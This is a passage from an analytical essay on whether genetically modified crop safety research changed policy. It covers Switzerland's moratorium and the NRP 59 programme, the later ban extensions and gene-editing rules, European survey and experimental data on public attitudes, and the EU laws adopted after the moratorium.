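If more than about 3 per cent of genetically modified crops were harmful, the probability of getting clean test results for 100 of them would be below 5 per cent. A hundred clean results would therefore be good evidence that fewer than about 3 per cent are harmful, provided that the tests would have detected the harm and that the next crop resembles the earlier ones.

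The second assumption often fails. Researchers can infer little about a crop that makes a medicine or tolerates drought from results for insect-resistant and herbicide-tolerant crops. In *Environmental Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, Noack, Engist and colleagues also expect crops with new traits to have different effects on health and the environment. Even crops with the same trait can carry different risks, as the monarch studies showed for two types of Bt maize, event 176 and MON 810.

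The National Academies proposed a middle way between these positions. Regulators would judge every new variety, GM or conventional, by how new its traits are, what harm they could do and how many people or other organisms would be exposed. Developers would analyse the plant's genes and chemistry in detail, and a variety with no worrying new trait or unexpected change would need no further tests. The evidence on the technique supports this approach, since it gives little reason to test a crop just for being GM, but regulators would still have to decide which differences are worrying.

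## The Swiss moratorium and the research programme attached to it

Switzerland is not in the EU and makes its own rules on GM crops. On 27 November 2005 its voters approved a five-year ban on growing them. Five days later the government commissioned a research programme on the crops' benefits and risks, wanting results in time to decide what should follow the ban. Britain had also linked its farm-scale trials to a decision, but they covered only four crops and one kind of harm. The Swiss programme covered GM plants in general, so it comes closest to a direct test of whether safety research changes policy.

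### The ban and the research commission

A Swiss popular initiative is a proposed constitutional amendment that goes to a national vote if supporters collect 100,000 valid signatures. The initiative that voters approved in 2005 banned importing or selling GM seed and living GM plants for farming, gardening or forestry, and GM animals for food production (Fedlex, *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»*, 2005). The government, known as the Federal Council or Bundesrat, had recommended rejection (Bundesrat, *Botschaft über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»*, 2004).

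Research and field trials remained legal, and so did the sale of approved GM food and feed. According to the Swiss Expert Committee for Biosafety's *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, the authorities have approved one GM soybean and three kinds of GM maize for this purpose. Unlike the EU's moratorium, the Swiss ban was a law with an end date. Even if the ban had expired, growing a GM crop would still have required a safety assessment and approval under the Gene Technology Act of 2004.

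On 2 December 2005 the Federal Council approved National Research Programme 59 (NRP 59) and gave the Swiss National Science Foundation SFr 12 million to run it. ECNH's *Release of genetically modified plants*, a report by the federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, traces the idea for the programme to a selection round in 2002–2003, before the moratorium vote. The vote gave the programme a purpose and a deadline. According to the Foundation's plan for the programme, *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*, many voters on both sides had wanted more knowledge before the next decision, due in 2009 or 2010.

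The programme could not meet that deadline in full. The foundation planned to start research in spring 2007 and field trials in spring 2008, publish an interim report in autumn 2009 and finish in 2011, but the ban ran out in November 2010. Even if every permit came through on time, the interim report could draw on at most two growing seasons.

On 1 July 2009, before the interim report was available, the Federal Council asked parliament to extend the ban by three years. The council's *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) states that the purpose was to gain time for scientific work. Parliament agreed to the extension, and the ethics committee confirms that the wish to wait for NRP 59 was one of the reasons. So the first effect of the research on policy was to help prolong the ban.

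### What the SFr 12 million paid for

The foundation set aside half of the budget, SFr 6 million, for biology, ecology and health, and SFr 2.5 million for economics, ethics, law and public attitudes. Research on how the authorities assess and approve GM plants and reviews of existing studies received SFr 1 million each, and outreach and related work received SFr 1.5 million. The foundation thought that earlier programmes had concentrated on risks and neglected benefits, and it doubted that results from large farms abroad would apply to small Swiss ones.

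The planners acknowledged the programme's limits. They had no money for comprehensive clinical studies of health. Research in other countries suggested that only large-scale studies could reveal real ecological effects, so Swiss ecologists would have to connect their work to such studies abroad. There was also no time to develop new GM plants, so scientists had to test existing ones, whether or not Swiss farmers had any use for them.

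Before the programme, scientists had carried out only three field trials of GM plants in Switzerland, in 1991, 1992 and 2004. The main new trials were of GM wheat. TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians* describes the work of Fabio Mascher, a plant disease specialist at the federal research station Agroscope, who tested how well the wheat resisted certain fungi and looked at the risk that the plants would spread.

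The ethics committee writes that most of the programme's money went to the wheat trials. If so, the trials cost more than the foundation had planned to spend on all the biology, ecology and health research. Such trials were expensive partly because of vandalism. The scientists accepted that future trial fields would need protection from it, which costs money without producing any data.

### The results of August 2012

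The final report came out on 28 August 2012. Of the programme's 30 projects, eleven studied the environmental risks of GM wheat, maize and strawberries. None found a negative effect on beneficial organisms, soil microbes or soil fertility, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*. Where studies recorded unwanted effects of GM crops, the scientists blamed farming practices such as monoculture, not genetic engineering.

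Thomas Bernauer, the foundation's delegate to the programme, described the null result carefully, saying that the programme "did not reveal any risk for human health or the environment". *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians* makes the stronger claim that there was "no risk of any kind". Small plots observed for a few seasons cannot support that claim, as the foundation's own remarks on large-scale studies imply. The scientists also found that plants behaved differently in greenhouses and in fields, so they wanted field trials to continue.

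The programme did no experiments on health and relied on published studies. News reports mention more than 1,000 studies, but that figure appears to cover all three literature reviews listed by the Swiss National Science Foundation. These covered medicine, biology, and economics and the social sciences, so the number of studies on health must be smaller. Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn’t ready for GM plants* summarises the conclusion that, on present knowledge, GM plants do no harm to health. It also mentions a possible benefit, which is that Bt maize can contain less of the poisons that moulds produce.

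The economic results were less encouraging for supporters of GM crops, as the available varieties offered Swiss farmers only modest gains. Those gains could grow if pests became a bigger problem, for example because of climate change, or if breeders combined several useful traits in one plant. A farmer's decision whether to plant GM crops would also depend on what the neighbours grew.

The programme concluded that keeping GM and other crops apart would cost little compared with the total cost of production, but one of its studies found that the larger distances and separate supply chains would cancel out any financial gain from GM crops. Both can be true if the gain is also small. For example, if a hectare costs SFr 4,000 to farm, separation adds SFr 80 and a GM variety saves SFr 70, then separation adds only 2 per cent to the farmer's costs but turns a gain of SFr 70 into a loss of SFr 10.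 The scientists suggested that farmers could lower the cost of separation by grouping GM fields in common zones, as in parts of Portugal.

Only a quarter of consumers were prepared to buy GM food, but 80 per cent wanted the freedom to choose between GM and conventional products. Supporters of the crops could cite the second figure to argue that a ban removes that choice, while opponents could cite it to argue that choice depends on labels and a reliable supply of GM-free food.

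### The complaint about industry data

SAG, an alliance critical of genetic engineering, attacked the report at once. A German campaign service took up the complaint in an article that GMWatch reprinted as *Swiss study concluding low risk from GMOs is based on industry data* (2012). Its writers said the favourable conclusion was unsurprising because the programme had used data from industry. As an example from the literature review, they cited an economist whom they linked to food companies such as Nestlé and Unilever. They supposed that there were many similar cases but named no others. Greenpeace Switzerland also questioned the independence of the health studies and said they were too short to show long-term effects.

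The programme had a good answer to the complaint about its field trials, because its scientists bought no seed from the large companies and got all their plants from Swiss public or university laboratories. It also aimed to do original research and not repeat work from abroad. This does not answer the complaint about health, where all the evidence came from other people's studies. But bias probably does not explain the whole conclusion, since Diels and colleagues found mostly favourable results even among articles without company ties.

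A stronger criticism would have been that five of the six review authors sat on the steering committee that the foundation had appointed to supervise the programme. They came from universities, public agencies and a consultancy, not from seed companies, but outside reviewers would have been more convincing in a dispute about independence.

### Parliament's decision before the findings

Most members of the lower house supported extending the ban before the final report was published. On 28 February 2012, six months before the report, Markus Ritter, a farmer and Christian Democrat member of parliament, proposed a motion to extend the ban to 2017. Including Ritter, 122 of the 200 members signed it. The Department of Home Affairs had received an interim report in 2009, so the signatories may have known roughly what to expect.

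The report did not change politicians' minds. The day after it appeared, the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger* asked leading members of parliament for their views and found that even those on the right favoured extending the ban. The government was willing to accept the motion to extend it. Business groups opposed the motion, arguing that a longer ban would harm innovation and Switzerland's position in biotechnology. Parliament extended the ban and has done so three more times since.

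| End date of the ban | Circumstances of the decision |
|---|---|
| November 2010 | Voters approve the original five years |
| November 2013 | The government wants to await NRP 59 |
| End of 2017 | Most of the lower house signs the motion before the final report |
| End of 2021 | The final report has been public for years |
| End of 2025 | The two chambers disagree about gene-edited plants and ask for a draft law |
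| End of 2030 | Parliament votes in June 2025, while the government prepares that law |

The ban was set for five years, but it will have lasted 25 if the latest extension runs its full course. The government cited the need to wait for the programme's results only for the first extension. Once the results were available, supporters of the ban could no longer give that reason, but they had several others.

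### Reasons that safety research could and could not address

Bernard Nicod, a member of the Swiss Farmers' Association's executive committee, gave the fullest statement from farmers in an interview with Swissinfo after the report. He was not against genetic engineering in principle. His first objection was that most consumers did not want GM food, and no business wants to produce something its customers refuse to buy. Research could have weakened this objection only indirectly, by making consumers less worried.

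Nicod also raised two objections that call for economics and law rather than toxicology. He thought that separating GM and conventional crops would be too expensive. Swiss fields lie close together, and farmers share machinery, which they would have to clean thoroughly between jobs. He was wrong to say that NRP 59 had not considered the costs of separation, but the study in which those costs cancelled out the gains supported him. He and his association had a better case on legal liability, which they said the programme had left out.

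Nicod's third concern was Switzerland's reputation. Swiss farmers face strong competition from neighbouring countries and rely on being different, so he feared that they would "disappear into the crowd" if they grew GM crops. Supporters of the ban had already hoped in 2005 that a GM-free label would set Swiss products apart. The value of such a label depends on what shoppers will pay for, so it can last even if many studies find GM crops safe. Bio Suisse, the organic farmers' association, also says it supports the moratorium because consumers want it.

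He also worried that farmers would come to depend on one or two multinational seed companies. Research on health and the environment does not address that concern either. Competition policy or publicly bred varieties might reduce such dependence, and the programme's plants had come from public laboratories.

Only one of Nicod's main objections was about a lack of safety evidence. He thought the programme had studied too narrow a range of environmental effects, and he wanted more research. This was reasonable, given the limits the planners themselves had set out. But he did not say which study would satisfy him, and the seven more cautious EU governments had not said which study would meet their 1999 condition either.

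The ethics committee had thought harder about what evidence should count. In its report, written shortly before the NRP 59 results came out, it rejected the view that a GM plant is just the original plant plus one new property. A new gene can affect several characteristics at once, and the environment can change how the plant develops. Tests can therefore give only provisional estimates of how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The committee agreed unanimously on this but not on what should follow:

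- A large majority would allow a GM plant to be released if scientists knew enough to assess its risks and those risks were acceptable for the people exposed to them.
- A small minority thought that some consequences might appear only in the distant future, so nobody should release GM plants for the foreseeable future.

No member would have allowed a release merely because its expected benefits outweighed its risks. Good safety research could determine whether the majority favoured a ban or an approval, but it could not change the minority's position, because the harm they feared might appear only after any study had ended.

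Parliament's decision is weak evidence about the influence of safety research, because NRP 59 reported low benefits as well as low risks. A politician who accepted the whole report could still have voted to keep the ban, since farmers would lose little by it and might keep a selling point. The Swiss Farmers' Association took a similar view, saying the research had shown that GM plants were of no use to agriculture. Parliament would presumably also have kept the ban if the programme had found serious harm. The safety results therefore probably made no difference to the outcome in 2012, but they might have mattered more if the programme had tested a crop that Swiss farmers wanted.

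### Gene editing and the draft Breeding Technologies Act

The debate changed when breeders began using gene editing, which can alter a plant without adding genes from another species. The NRP 59 trials ended before breeders had CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, so they could not have tested such plants. According to naturalsciences.ch's *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*, the Federal Council ruled that these plants count as GMOs, so the ban applies to them. In 2021 the two chambers of parliament disagreed about whether it should, but they eventually extended the ban and told the government to draft risk-based rules.

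The Swiss government put a draft Breeding Technologies Act out for consultation in spring 2025. It would create a separate approval process for plants from new genomic techniques, using criteria taken from the EU's plans. The draft is stricter than the regulation the EU adopted in 2026, which exempts many of these plants from risk assessment. Every plant produced with these techniques would need an environmental risk assessment, done in Switzerland or abroad, and consumers would have to be able to recognise the products.

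The scientists of NRP 59 had questioned whether it makes sense to judge a plant by the technique that produced it. The draft only partly matches their view, because it still singles out plants by technique. Its criteria come from EU law, and a new technology and a split in parliament prompted it. There is therefore little sign that the programme's findings led to the draft, though they may have made some politicians more willing to consider it.

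Opponents still describe the science as unsettled. *Für gentechnikfreie Lebensmittel* (SP, 2025), a Social Democratic Party signature sheet for a new popular initiative, calls the effects of GMOs uncertain, thirteen years after NRP 59 reported. In April 2026 SAG (2026) objected to an application for a new field trial, which was to go through a simplified procedure because earlier trials had been comparable. SAG answered that the parent variety and the position of the inserted gene were different, which could cause unintended effects. This is a fair technical point, but SAG also raised objections that no result from the trial could remove: a patent on the gene, possible conflicts of interest and the low acceptance of genetic engineering in Switzerland.

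The new initiative would keep strict controls after the moratorium ends and protect GM-free farming and consumers' right to choose. Le News' *Swiss anti GM initiative gathers enough signatures for a vote* (2026) lists Bio Suisse, Greenpeace and the Small Farmers' Association among the initiative's backers, along with politicians from the right-wing Swiss People's Party to the Greens. The organisers submitted it on 27 February 2026, and Le News reported more than 137,000 signatures.

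The Federal Chancellery, which checks initiatives, announced on 18 June that only 96,200 signatures were valid, so the initiative had failed, according to La Télé's *Initiative pour la protection des aliments échoue* (2026). Several hundred of the sheets in the packages belonged to other initiatives. The organisers say they handed in 104,015 signatures certified by local authorities. After surveying 240 municipalities, they concluded that at least 5,000 had gone missing and announced a criminal complaint against unknown persons, Lercher reports in *Plötzlich fehlen 5000 Unterschriften*. They also said they would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

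The initiative behind the original ban had 120,824 valid signatures in 2003, according to the Bundeskanzlei's *Eidgenössische Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»*. The official count for 2026 was a fifth lower, but this is weak evidence of declining opposition because the number also depends on how well a campaign is organised, and the organisers dispute the count.

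The EU's decision in June 2026 to relax its rules put pressure on both sides in Switzerland. Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, reports that the industry association Science Industries praised the EU for an innovation-friendly framework. The Association for GM-free Food, which organised the initiative, worried about imports. Swiss law forbids undeclared GM products, but under the EU's new rules many gene-edited plants will carry a label only on the seed. The association therefore wants the government to develop tests that can identify these products and to check imports nationwide.

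## Surveys and experiments on public attitudes

Swiss farmers cited consumers' reluctance as a reason for keeping GM crops out, and the EU ministers of 1999 cited the need to restore public confidence. Safety research could therefore have changed policy indirectly by making the public less worried. The longest record of what Europeans thought comes from the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, which covered biotechnology in 1991, 1993, 1996, 1999, 2002, 2005 and 2010.

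### What the Eurobarometer asked

The survey samples grew as the EU added members. *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000) reports a 1999 sample of 16,082 people in fifteen member states. Interviewers met them between 1 November and 15 December, about five months after the ministers' declarations, according to *The Europeans and biotechnology* (European Commission, 2000). The 2002 sample was about the same size. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, 2006) reports 25,000 respondents, roughly 1,000 per country. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (European Commission, 2010) covers 30,800 people in 32 countries, including five outside the EU.

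In each round from 1996, respondents heard a description of GM food and then said how far they agreed that it should be encouraged, but the description changed over time. In 1999 it was "using modern biotechnology in the production of foods", for example to add protein, keep food fresh for longer or change the taste. In 2010 interviewers spoke of plants or microbes "changed by altering their genes", for example to resist disease, improve food quality or grow faster. The 1999 description included clearer benefits for shoppers and did not mention genes, so the change in wording may explain some of the later fall in support.

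The 2010 survey suggests how much wording can matter. Interviewers also described apple trees with a disease-resistance gene from another species, such as a bacterium, and said that growers would need little pesticide. Of those with an opinion, 33 per cent supported these apples and 27 per cent supported GM food, though the technique is the same. The gap was larger on environmental safety, with 55 per cent considering the apples harmless to the environment and 30 per cent considering GM food harmless to it.

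### Support for GM food, 1996–2010

The table shows the percentage of respondents who agreed that GM food should be encouraged, leaving out those who answered "don't know". The country figures come from the European Commission's 2010 survey report. The last row is a simple average of the fifteen countries that belonged to the EU throughout, so that new members do not affect the trend.

| Country | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
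|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |
| France | 43 | 28 | 28 | 23 | 16 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Average of fifteen states | 50 | 39 | 42 | 32 | 28 |

Only half of the 2010 sample answered the questions on GM food, which leaves roughly 420 people with an opinion in a typical country. A figure near 30 per cent therefore has a margin of error of at least four points either way. Small changes in one country could be due to chance, but the fall in the average is too large for that.

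Average support fell by about ten points between 1996 and 1999, and by about another ten between 2002 and 2005. The largest fall in the first period was in Greece, where Gaskell thought a national campaign with supermarket boycotts might have caused it. Support in Spain fell by 18 points between 2005 and 2010, although Spanish farmers grew most of the EU's GM maize. In Britain, support recovered twice. *Climate change for biotechnology?* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) also found less opposition there after 1999.

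The higher figures for opposition often quoted in news reports came from a different calculation. Gaskell combined four answers, counting as opponents those who called GM food useless, risky and immoral and did not want to encourage it. Opponents rose from 39 to 53 per cent across the EU between 1996 and 1999. In 1999 they made up 53 per cent in Britain, 65 per cent in France and 81 per cent in Greece. The Greek figures add up to only 95 per cent, so at least one of them must be wrong.

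These percentages cover only what Gaskell called the "decided public", people whose four answers fitted one of three common patterns. More than half of the respondents in 1999 did not fit any of them or left a question unanswered. His figures for the whole sample tell a milder story:

| Share of all respondents | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, including those who saw a risk | 32% | 21% |
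| Opponents | 20% | 24% |
| Everyone else | 48% | 55% |

The share of Europeans who consistently supported GM food fell by a third in three years, while the share who consistently opposed it rose by only four percentage points. Each survey sampled different people, so the results cannot show who changed their minds, but many Europeans appear to have moved from support to doubt or indifference rather than firm opposition.

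Between 2005 and 2010, the share of all respondents who did not want to encourage GM food rose from 57 to 61 per cent, and the share who did fell from 27 to 23 per cent. In both years, 16 per cent had no opinion. The text of the 2010 report gives the share unwilling to support GM food as 57 per cent, but its chart shows that this was the 2005 figure.

### The same technique in medicine

Europeans had no general objection to moving genes between species. In 1999 the Eurobarometer asked the same four questions about putting human genes into bacteria to make medicines such as insulin. Only 13 per cent of the decided public opposed this, compared with 34 per cent for GM crops and 53 per cent for GM food.

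Most supporters of GM medicines thought they carried some risk. Among people who had made up their minds, 47 per cent saw a risk in GM medicines but still supported them, while 40 per cent supported them and saw no risk. Only 25 per cent saw a risk in GM food but still supported it.

The 2010 figures for medicine are less useful for comparison. About 63 per cent approved of gene therapy, which treats inherited diseases by changing a patient's genes, but most of them chose "approve as long as this is regulated by strict laws". Only 11 per cent approved without that condition. The question about GM food did not offer a conditional answer, and some opponents of GM food might have chosen one if it had.

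### Opinion before and after the research volumes

The Commission published its first research volume in October 2001, between the 1999 and 2002 surveys. Average support in the fifteen states rose from 39 per cent to 42 per cent between those surveys, rising in eight countries, falling in six and staying the same in France. By 2005 the average had dropped to 32 per cent, so any contribution the volume made to the rise did not last.

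People's views on safety also changed little. In a separate 2001 survey, Eurobarometer's *Europeans, Science and Technology*, 56 per cent of respondents said that food based on GMOs was dangerous. Four years later the figure was 54 per cent, according to GMWatch's *GM food is dangerous say majority of Europeans* (2005). The EU had gained ten members by then, so the two groups are not quite comparable, but the figures show no sign of the reassurance that the research commissioners had hoped for.

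The surveys cannot show whether the second volume affected public attitudes. Interviewers carried out the last biotechnology survey in the series in February 2010, months before the Commission published the volume.

Even for the first volume, the timing cannot prove that research had no effect. With about 12,000 opinions in each survey, a comparison can reliably detect a change of at least roughly two percentage points. If one European in a hundred heard about the results, and hearing about them raised support in this group by 20 points, average support would rise by only 0.2 points, too little to detect. With the same 20-point effect, the volume would have had to reach one person in ten to produce a detectable change.

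The surveys also had no comparison group, because all fifteen countries had access to the same research. In the same years, supermarkets in those countries withdrew GM products, ministers argued over labelling and campaigners warned of dangers. Support might have fallen further without the research, but the surveys do show that the research did not reverse the long decline.

### Later surveys and gene editing

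Surveys for EFSA continued to cover GM food, but they measured worry rather than support. In 2010, 66 per cent of respondents said they were worried about GMOs in food or drink. In 2019, interviewers showed people a list of food safety topics and let them choose up to five that concerned them most. GM ingredients were chosen by 27 per cent, far fewer than chose residues of antibiotics or pesticides. The drop mostly reflects the new question, because someone can be worried about GM food without counting it among their five main concerns.

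The 2019 list also included gene editing. About a fifth of respondents had heard of it, and 4 per cent chose it as a main concern. The low level of concern is a sign of unfamiliarity more than acceptance, since people rarely worry about things they haven't heard of.

In the 2010 Eurobarometer, interviewers also described a "cisgenic" apple tree, which carries an added gene from wild crab apples. Responses to it are a better clue to opinions about gene editing because the tree, like many gene-edited plants, has no DNA from an unrelated species. Support was 55 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the apple with a gene from an unrelated species, and in 24 countries, including Austria, most people with an opinion were in favour.

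Interviewers told respondents that both apples would need less pesticide, so that benefit cannot explain the 22-point gap. Respondents were less likely to call the cisgenic apple unnatural (57 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for the transgenic one). The order of the questions may also have mattered, because people heard about the bacterial or animal gene first, which may have made the crab apple gene seem mild by comparison. The survey gave respondents no safety research to react to.

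### GM Nation?

Britain's GM Nation? debate gave people time to discuss GM crops, whereas surveys record quick answers from people who may never have thought about them. An independent board ran the debate with government money in June and July 2003, before the results of the farm-scale trials were published.

Anyone could attend one of about 675 open meetings, and the organisers received some 37,000 feedback forms. Of the respondents, 86 per cent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food, and 54 per cent wanted GM crops never to be grown in Britain. But people with strong views are more likely to go to a meeting or fill in a form, and campaign groups had encouraged their supporters to take part.

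The board also recruited 77 people from different backgrounds who had not been involved in the issue. They met twice in closed groups, two weeks apart, and looked into the subject in between. At first they were less hostile and less certain than people at the open meetings. By the second meeting they accepted more of the possible benefits, especially for medicine and poor countries, but were also more worried about the risks. The board concluded that the more people engage with GM issues, the more their attitudes harden.

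This is suggestive but not strong evidence against the idea that learning about GM crops reassures people, because there were only 77 participants and no comparison group. The participants also learned about the whole controversy, including the arguments of campaigners and companies, not just the results of safety research.

Soon afterwards, Nick Pidgeon and colleagues at the University of East Anglia surveyed a representative sample of 1,363 people and found that 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and about two fifths were neither for nor against. Public hostility was therefore much weaker than the open meetings had suggested, although it was true that few people wanted the products.

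### What shoppers bought

People don't have to spend money to answer a survey, so some researchers studied purchases instead. CONSUMERCHOICE, an EU-funded project that ran from 2006 to 2008, looked at shoppers in ten countries. Vivian Moses, who worked in London, led the project. His partners included the industry association EuropaBio and BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups.

The team first visited supermarkets to see which products had a GM label. They found few, mostly cooking oils or foods made with them, such as margarine and crisps. The European Commission's 2010 research volume is inconsistent about where these products were sold. Its text lists Germany, Sweden, Slovenia and Greece as having none, but a table shows 29 GM-labelled products in Germany, 22 in Sweden and 13 in Slovenia.

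The researchers then used barcode records to identify 500 people who had bought at least one GM-labelled product in 2007 and 500 who had not, and gave both groups the same questionnaire. Their answers were much the same. Of the buyers, 48 per cent believed they did not buy GM food, while 23 per cent of the non-buyers believed they did. Only 30 per cent of all respondents said they were careful never to buy it.

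Moses's team concluded that most people do not actively avoid GM food and are not greatly concerned about it. The first conclusion is well supported. The project also questioned Polish and British people living in the United States, where GM food had no label, and 73 per cent of them made no effort to avoid it.

Nearly 60 per cent of respondents said they could not tell a GM product from a conventional one. Half of the buyers seem to have bought GM products, such as margarine, without noticing the label, so they had not chosen GM food. The results show that most people were not thinking about GM food while they shopped, but not what they would do if they noticed it.

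In *Do consumers really refuse to buy genetically modified food?*, Noussair, Robin and Ruffieux (2004) ran an experiment in France in which people bid real money for food, and made sure they knew which products contained GMOs. About 35 per cent refused to buy the GM product at any price, 42 per cent would buy it if it was cheap enough, and 23 per cent would buy it without a discount. In the 2002 Eurobarometer, only 28 per cent of French people with an opinion wanted to encourage GM food. Many of those who opposed it in a survey would apparently buy it if the price was low enough.

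### Experiments with information

In March 2003 the Commission put a lack of information first in the title of its press release on cancelled GMO projects, which Times Higher Education reprinted. Busquin responded to that month's survey results by calling for Europe to "reverse the trend", according to CORDIS's *Sceptical public leads biotech companies to turn their backs on EU*. If a lack of information was the problem, people who received good information should have become more favourable to GMOs.

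Scholderer and Frewer (2003) tested whether information about GM foods changed consumers' attitudes and choices in *The biotechnology communication paradox*, an experiment with 1,655 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain. Some participants read one of several kinds of material about GM foods, while a control group read none. They all then gave their opinions and chose between products. None of the materials improved attitudes, and people who had read them were less likely than the control group to choose a GM product. Scholderer and Frewer thought the information had reminded people of views they already held and made them act on them.

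This experiment provides better evidence than the surveys because it compares people who received information with similar people who did not. It also rules out the explanation that people never received the information. But participants read the material only once, and it was written to promote understanding of particular products rather than report on a large body of safety research.

The 2001 Eurobarometer included a 13-question science quiz. The table compares people's scores with their answers on whether food based on GMOs is dangerous. The last column excludes people who answered "don't know".

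| Correct answers | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Don't know | Dangerous, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 48% | 8% | 44% | 86% |
| 5–6 | 60% | 12% | 28% | 83% |
| 7–8 | 61% | 17% | 22% | 78% |
| 9–10 | 57% | 20% | 23% | 74% |
| 11–13 | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

Among people who had an opinion, the share who thought GM food dangerous fell steadily with knowledge, from 86 per cent in the lowest-scoring group to 67 per cent in the highest. Eurobarometer concluded that the feeling of danger varied only slightly with knowledge, which is true of all respondents taken together, because people with low scores often had no opinion. Even in the best-informed group, most people with an opinion thought the food dangerous. Similarly, the 2010 survey found that most people with a science degree did not support GM food.

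In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues also measured how much people thought they knew. They surveyed a representative sample of Americans, then repeated the work in the United States, France and Germany. The strongest opponents scored lowest on a science test but rated their own understanding of GM food highest. People who already feel well informed have little reason to look for new research or to let it change their minds. But the finding applies to the most extreme opponents, and most Europeans held milder views.

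In at least one experiment, teaching people the science in depth did improve their opinion of GM food. McPhetres, Rutjens and colleagues (2019) report in *Modifying attitudes about modified foods* that undergraduates who spent five weeks learning how genetic modification works became more positive about it, saw less risk in GM food and were more willing to eat it. However, five weeks of lessons teach far more than a leaflet can, and students may be easier to persuade than the general public.

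Information about benefits can also make people more willing to eat GM food. Lusk and colleagues (2004) ran auctions in the United States, England and France in which people named the payment they would need to eat a GM food. Those who had read about benefits to health, the environment or poor countries asked for less money on average. The effect depended on what people already thought of biotechnology.

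### Why the research did not persuade more people

Most people probably never heard of the research. The team behind GMO-COMPASS, an EU-funded website on GM crops, wrote in the Commission's 2010 volume that safety results were "hardly known to the public". This was an impression rather than a measurement, but the site's visitor numbers support it. About 250,000 people visited between 2005 and early 2007, which is about one for every 2,000 EU residents, even if all the visitors were European. The team treated the growing number of visitors as proof of success but did not report whether the site changed anyone's opinion.

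Better publicity alone would probably not have been enough, given what Scholderer and Frewer found. In the 2010 survey, according to a Greenpeace statement reprinted in GMWatch's *Eurobarometer* (2010), 64 per cent of people who had already heard of GM food were against encouraging it, compared with 45 per cent of those who had not. Part of that gap probably reflects people who had no opinion because they had never heard of GM food.

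Lack of trust may be another reason. Participants in Gaskell's focus groups suspected that governments could not regulate an industry they were also promoting, and that scientists on television might have a financial interest. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) found that people with more trust in government, industry and shops were more likely to see benefits in GM food and less likely to see risks.

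Changes in trust do not explain the decline in support for GM food. The European Commission's 2010 survey found that trust in the biotechnology industry had risen a great deal since 1999 and trust in national governments had risen since 2005, yet support for GM food fell over both periods. University scientists, who did much of the EU's safety research, were among the most trusted groups. Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003) found in an experiment that people's attitudes to GM food largely determined which sources they trusted, rather than the reverse. Someone who dislikes GM food may therefore distrust a scientist because of a reassuring result.

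Many people also saw no reason to want GM food. In Gaskell and colleagues' discussion groups in ten countries, participants asked why anyone should change food that was already good and plentiful. The team then sorted respondents to the 1999 survey by whether they thought GM food posed a risk to future generations and whether they thought it would benefit many people.

| View of GM food | Share of respondents | Attitude to encouraging it |
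|---|---|---|
| Benefit, no risk | 14% | 81% in favour |
| Benefit and risk | 18% | 52% in favour |
| Risk, no benefit | 62% | 83% against |
| Neither | 6% | Not given |

The table allows a rough estimate of how much safety research could have raised support. If the research had convinced everyone in the second group that there was no risk, and they had become as favourable as the first group, support in the whole population would have risen by about five points (18 per cent of 29 points). If everyone in the third group had come to see a benefit and become as favourable as the second, support would have risen by at least 21 points. Both figures are probably too high, because people who see benefits differ from the others in many ways. The estimate also does not cover what would happen if the third group stopped seeing a risk but still saw no benefit.

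Gaskell and colleagues concluded that a lack of benefits influenced public attitudes more than perceived risks did. Allum, Bauer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the same survey in *Biotechnology and the European public*. The results for medicine support this conclusion, as do the auctions, where information about benefits changed behaviour.

In the 2010 survey, by contrast, views on safety predicted support for GM food much better than views on benefits did. This may be because the questions differed. In 1999 people judged risks to society and future generations, while in 2010 they said whether GM food was safe for themselves and their families. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people often decide whether they like something first and judge its risks accordingly. If so, many people may have called GM food unsafe because they disliked it, and research on its safety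 would have had little effect on them.

Some objections had nothing to do with measurable risk. In 1999, 90 per cent of opponents agreed that GM food "threatens the natural order", a claim that feeding trials cannot test. Half of the supporters agreed too, so the belief does not always lead to opposition. Gaskell and colleagues found that people's views on whether an application was morally acceptable predicted their support considerably better than their views on whether it was risky.

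Hellemans reports in *Consumer fear cancels European GM research* that 86 per cent of respondents in the fifteen EU member states in 2001 wanted GM food introduced only if it was proven safe. Such a statement is easy to agree with, and the question did not specify what would count as proof.

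## The record of laws, votes and court rulings after the research

Safety research could have changed the rules without changing public opinion, because ministers and officials receive scientific advice that few voters see. The dates and wording of the EU's laws, and its votes on individual crops, give some idea of which decisions research influenced and which are better explained by something else.

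### The laws that ended the moratorium

In March 2001 the EU adopted Directive 2001/18, which replaced Directive 90/220 as the law on releasing GMOs into the environment. In January 2002 it created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). In September 2003 it adopted Regulation 1829/2003 on GM food and feed and Regulation 1830/2003 on labelling and traceability.

Ministers agreed on stricter approval rules in June 1999, and legislators finished the directive seven months before the Commission published its first research volume. The volume came too late to influence the text, though some officials probably knew the results of individual projects. The directive did not satisfy every government that had demanded a stricter law. The French and Italian delegates abstained when the Council adopted it, according to a European Parliament summary.

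The directive requires companies to monitor a GM crop after approval. Its preamble, reproduced on EUR-Lex, makes checking for cumulative long-term effects a compulsory part of that monitoring. No study had established such effects in an approved crop, so legislators were guarding against what short experiments might miss. The ten-year limit on consents has a similar purpose, since a company applying for renewal must address any evidence that has appeared in the meantime.

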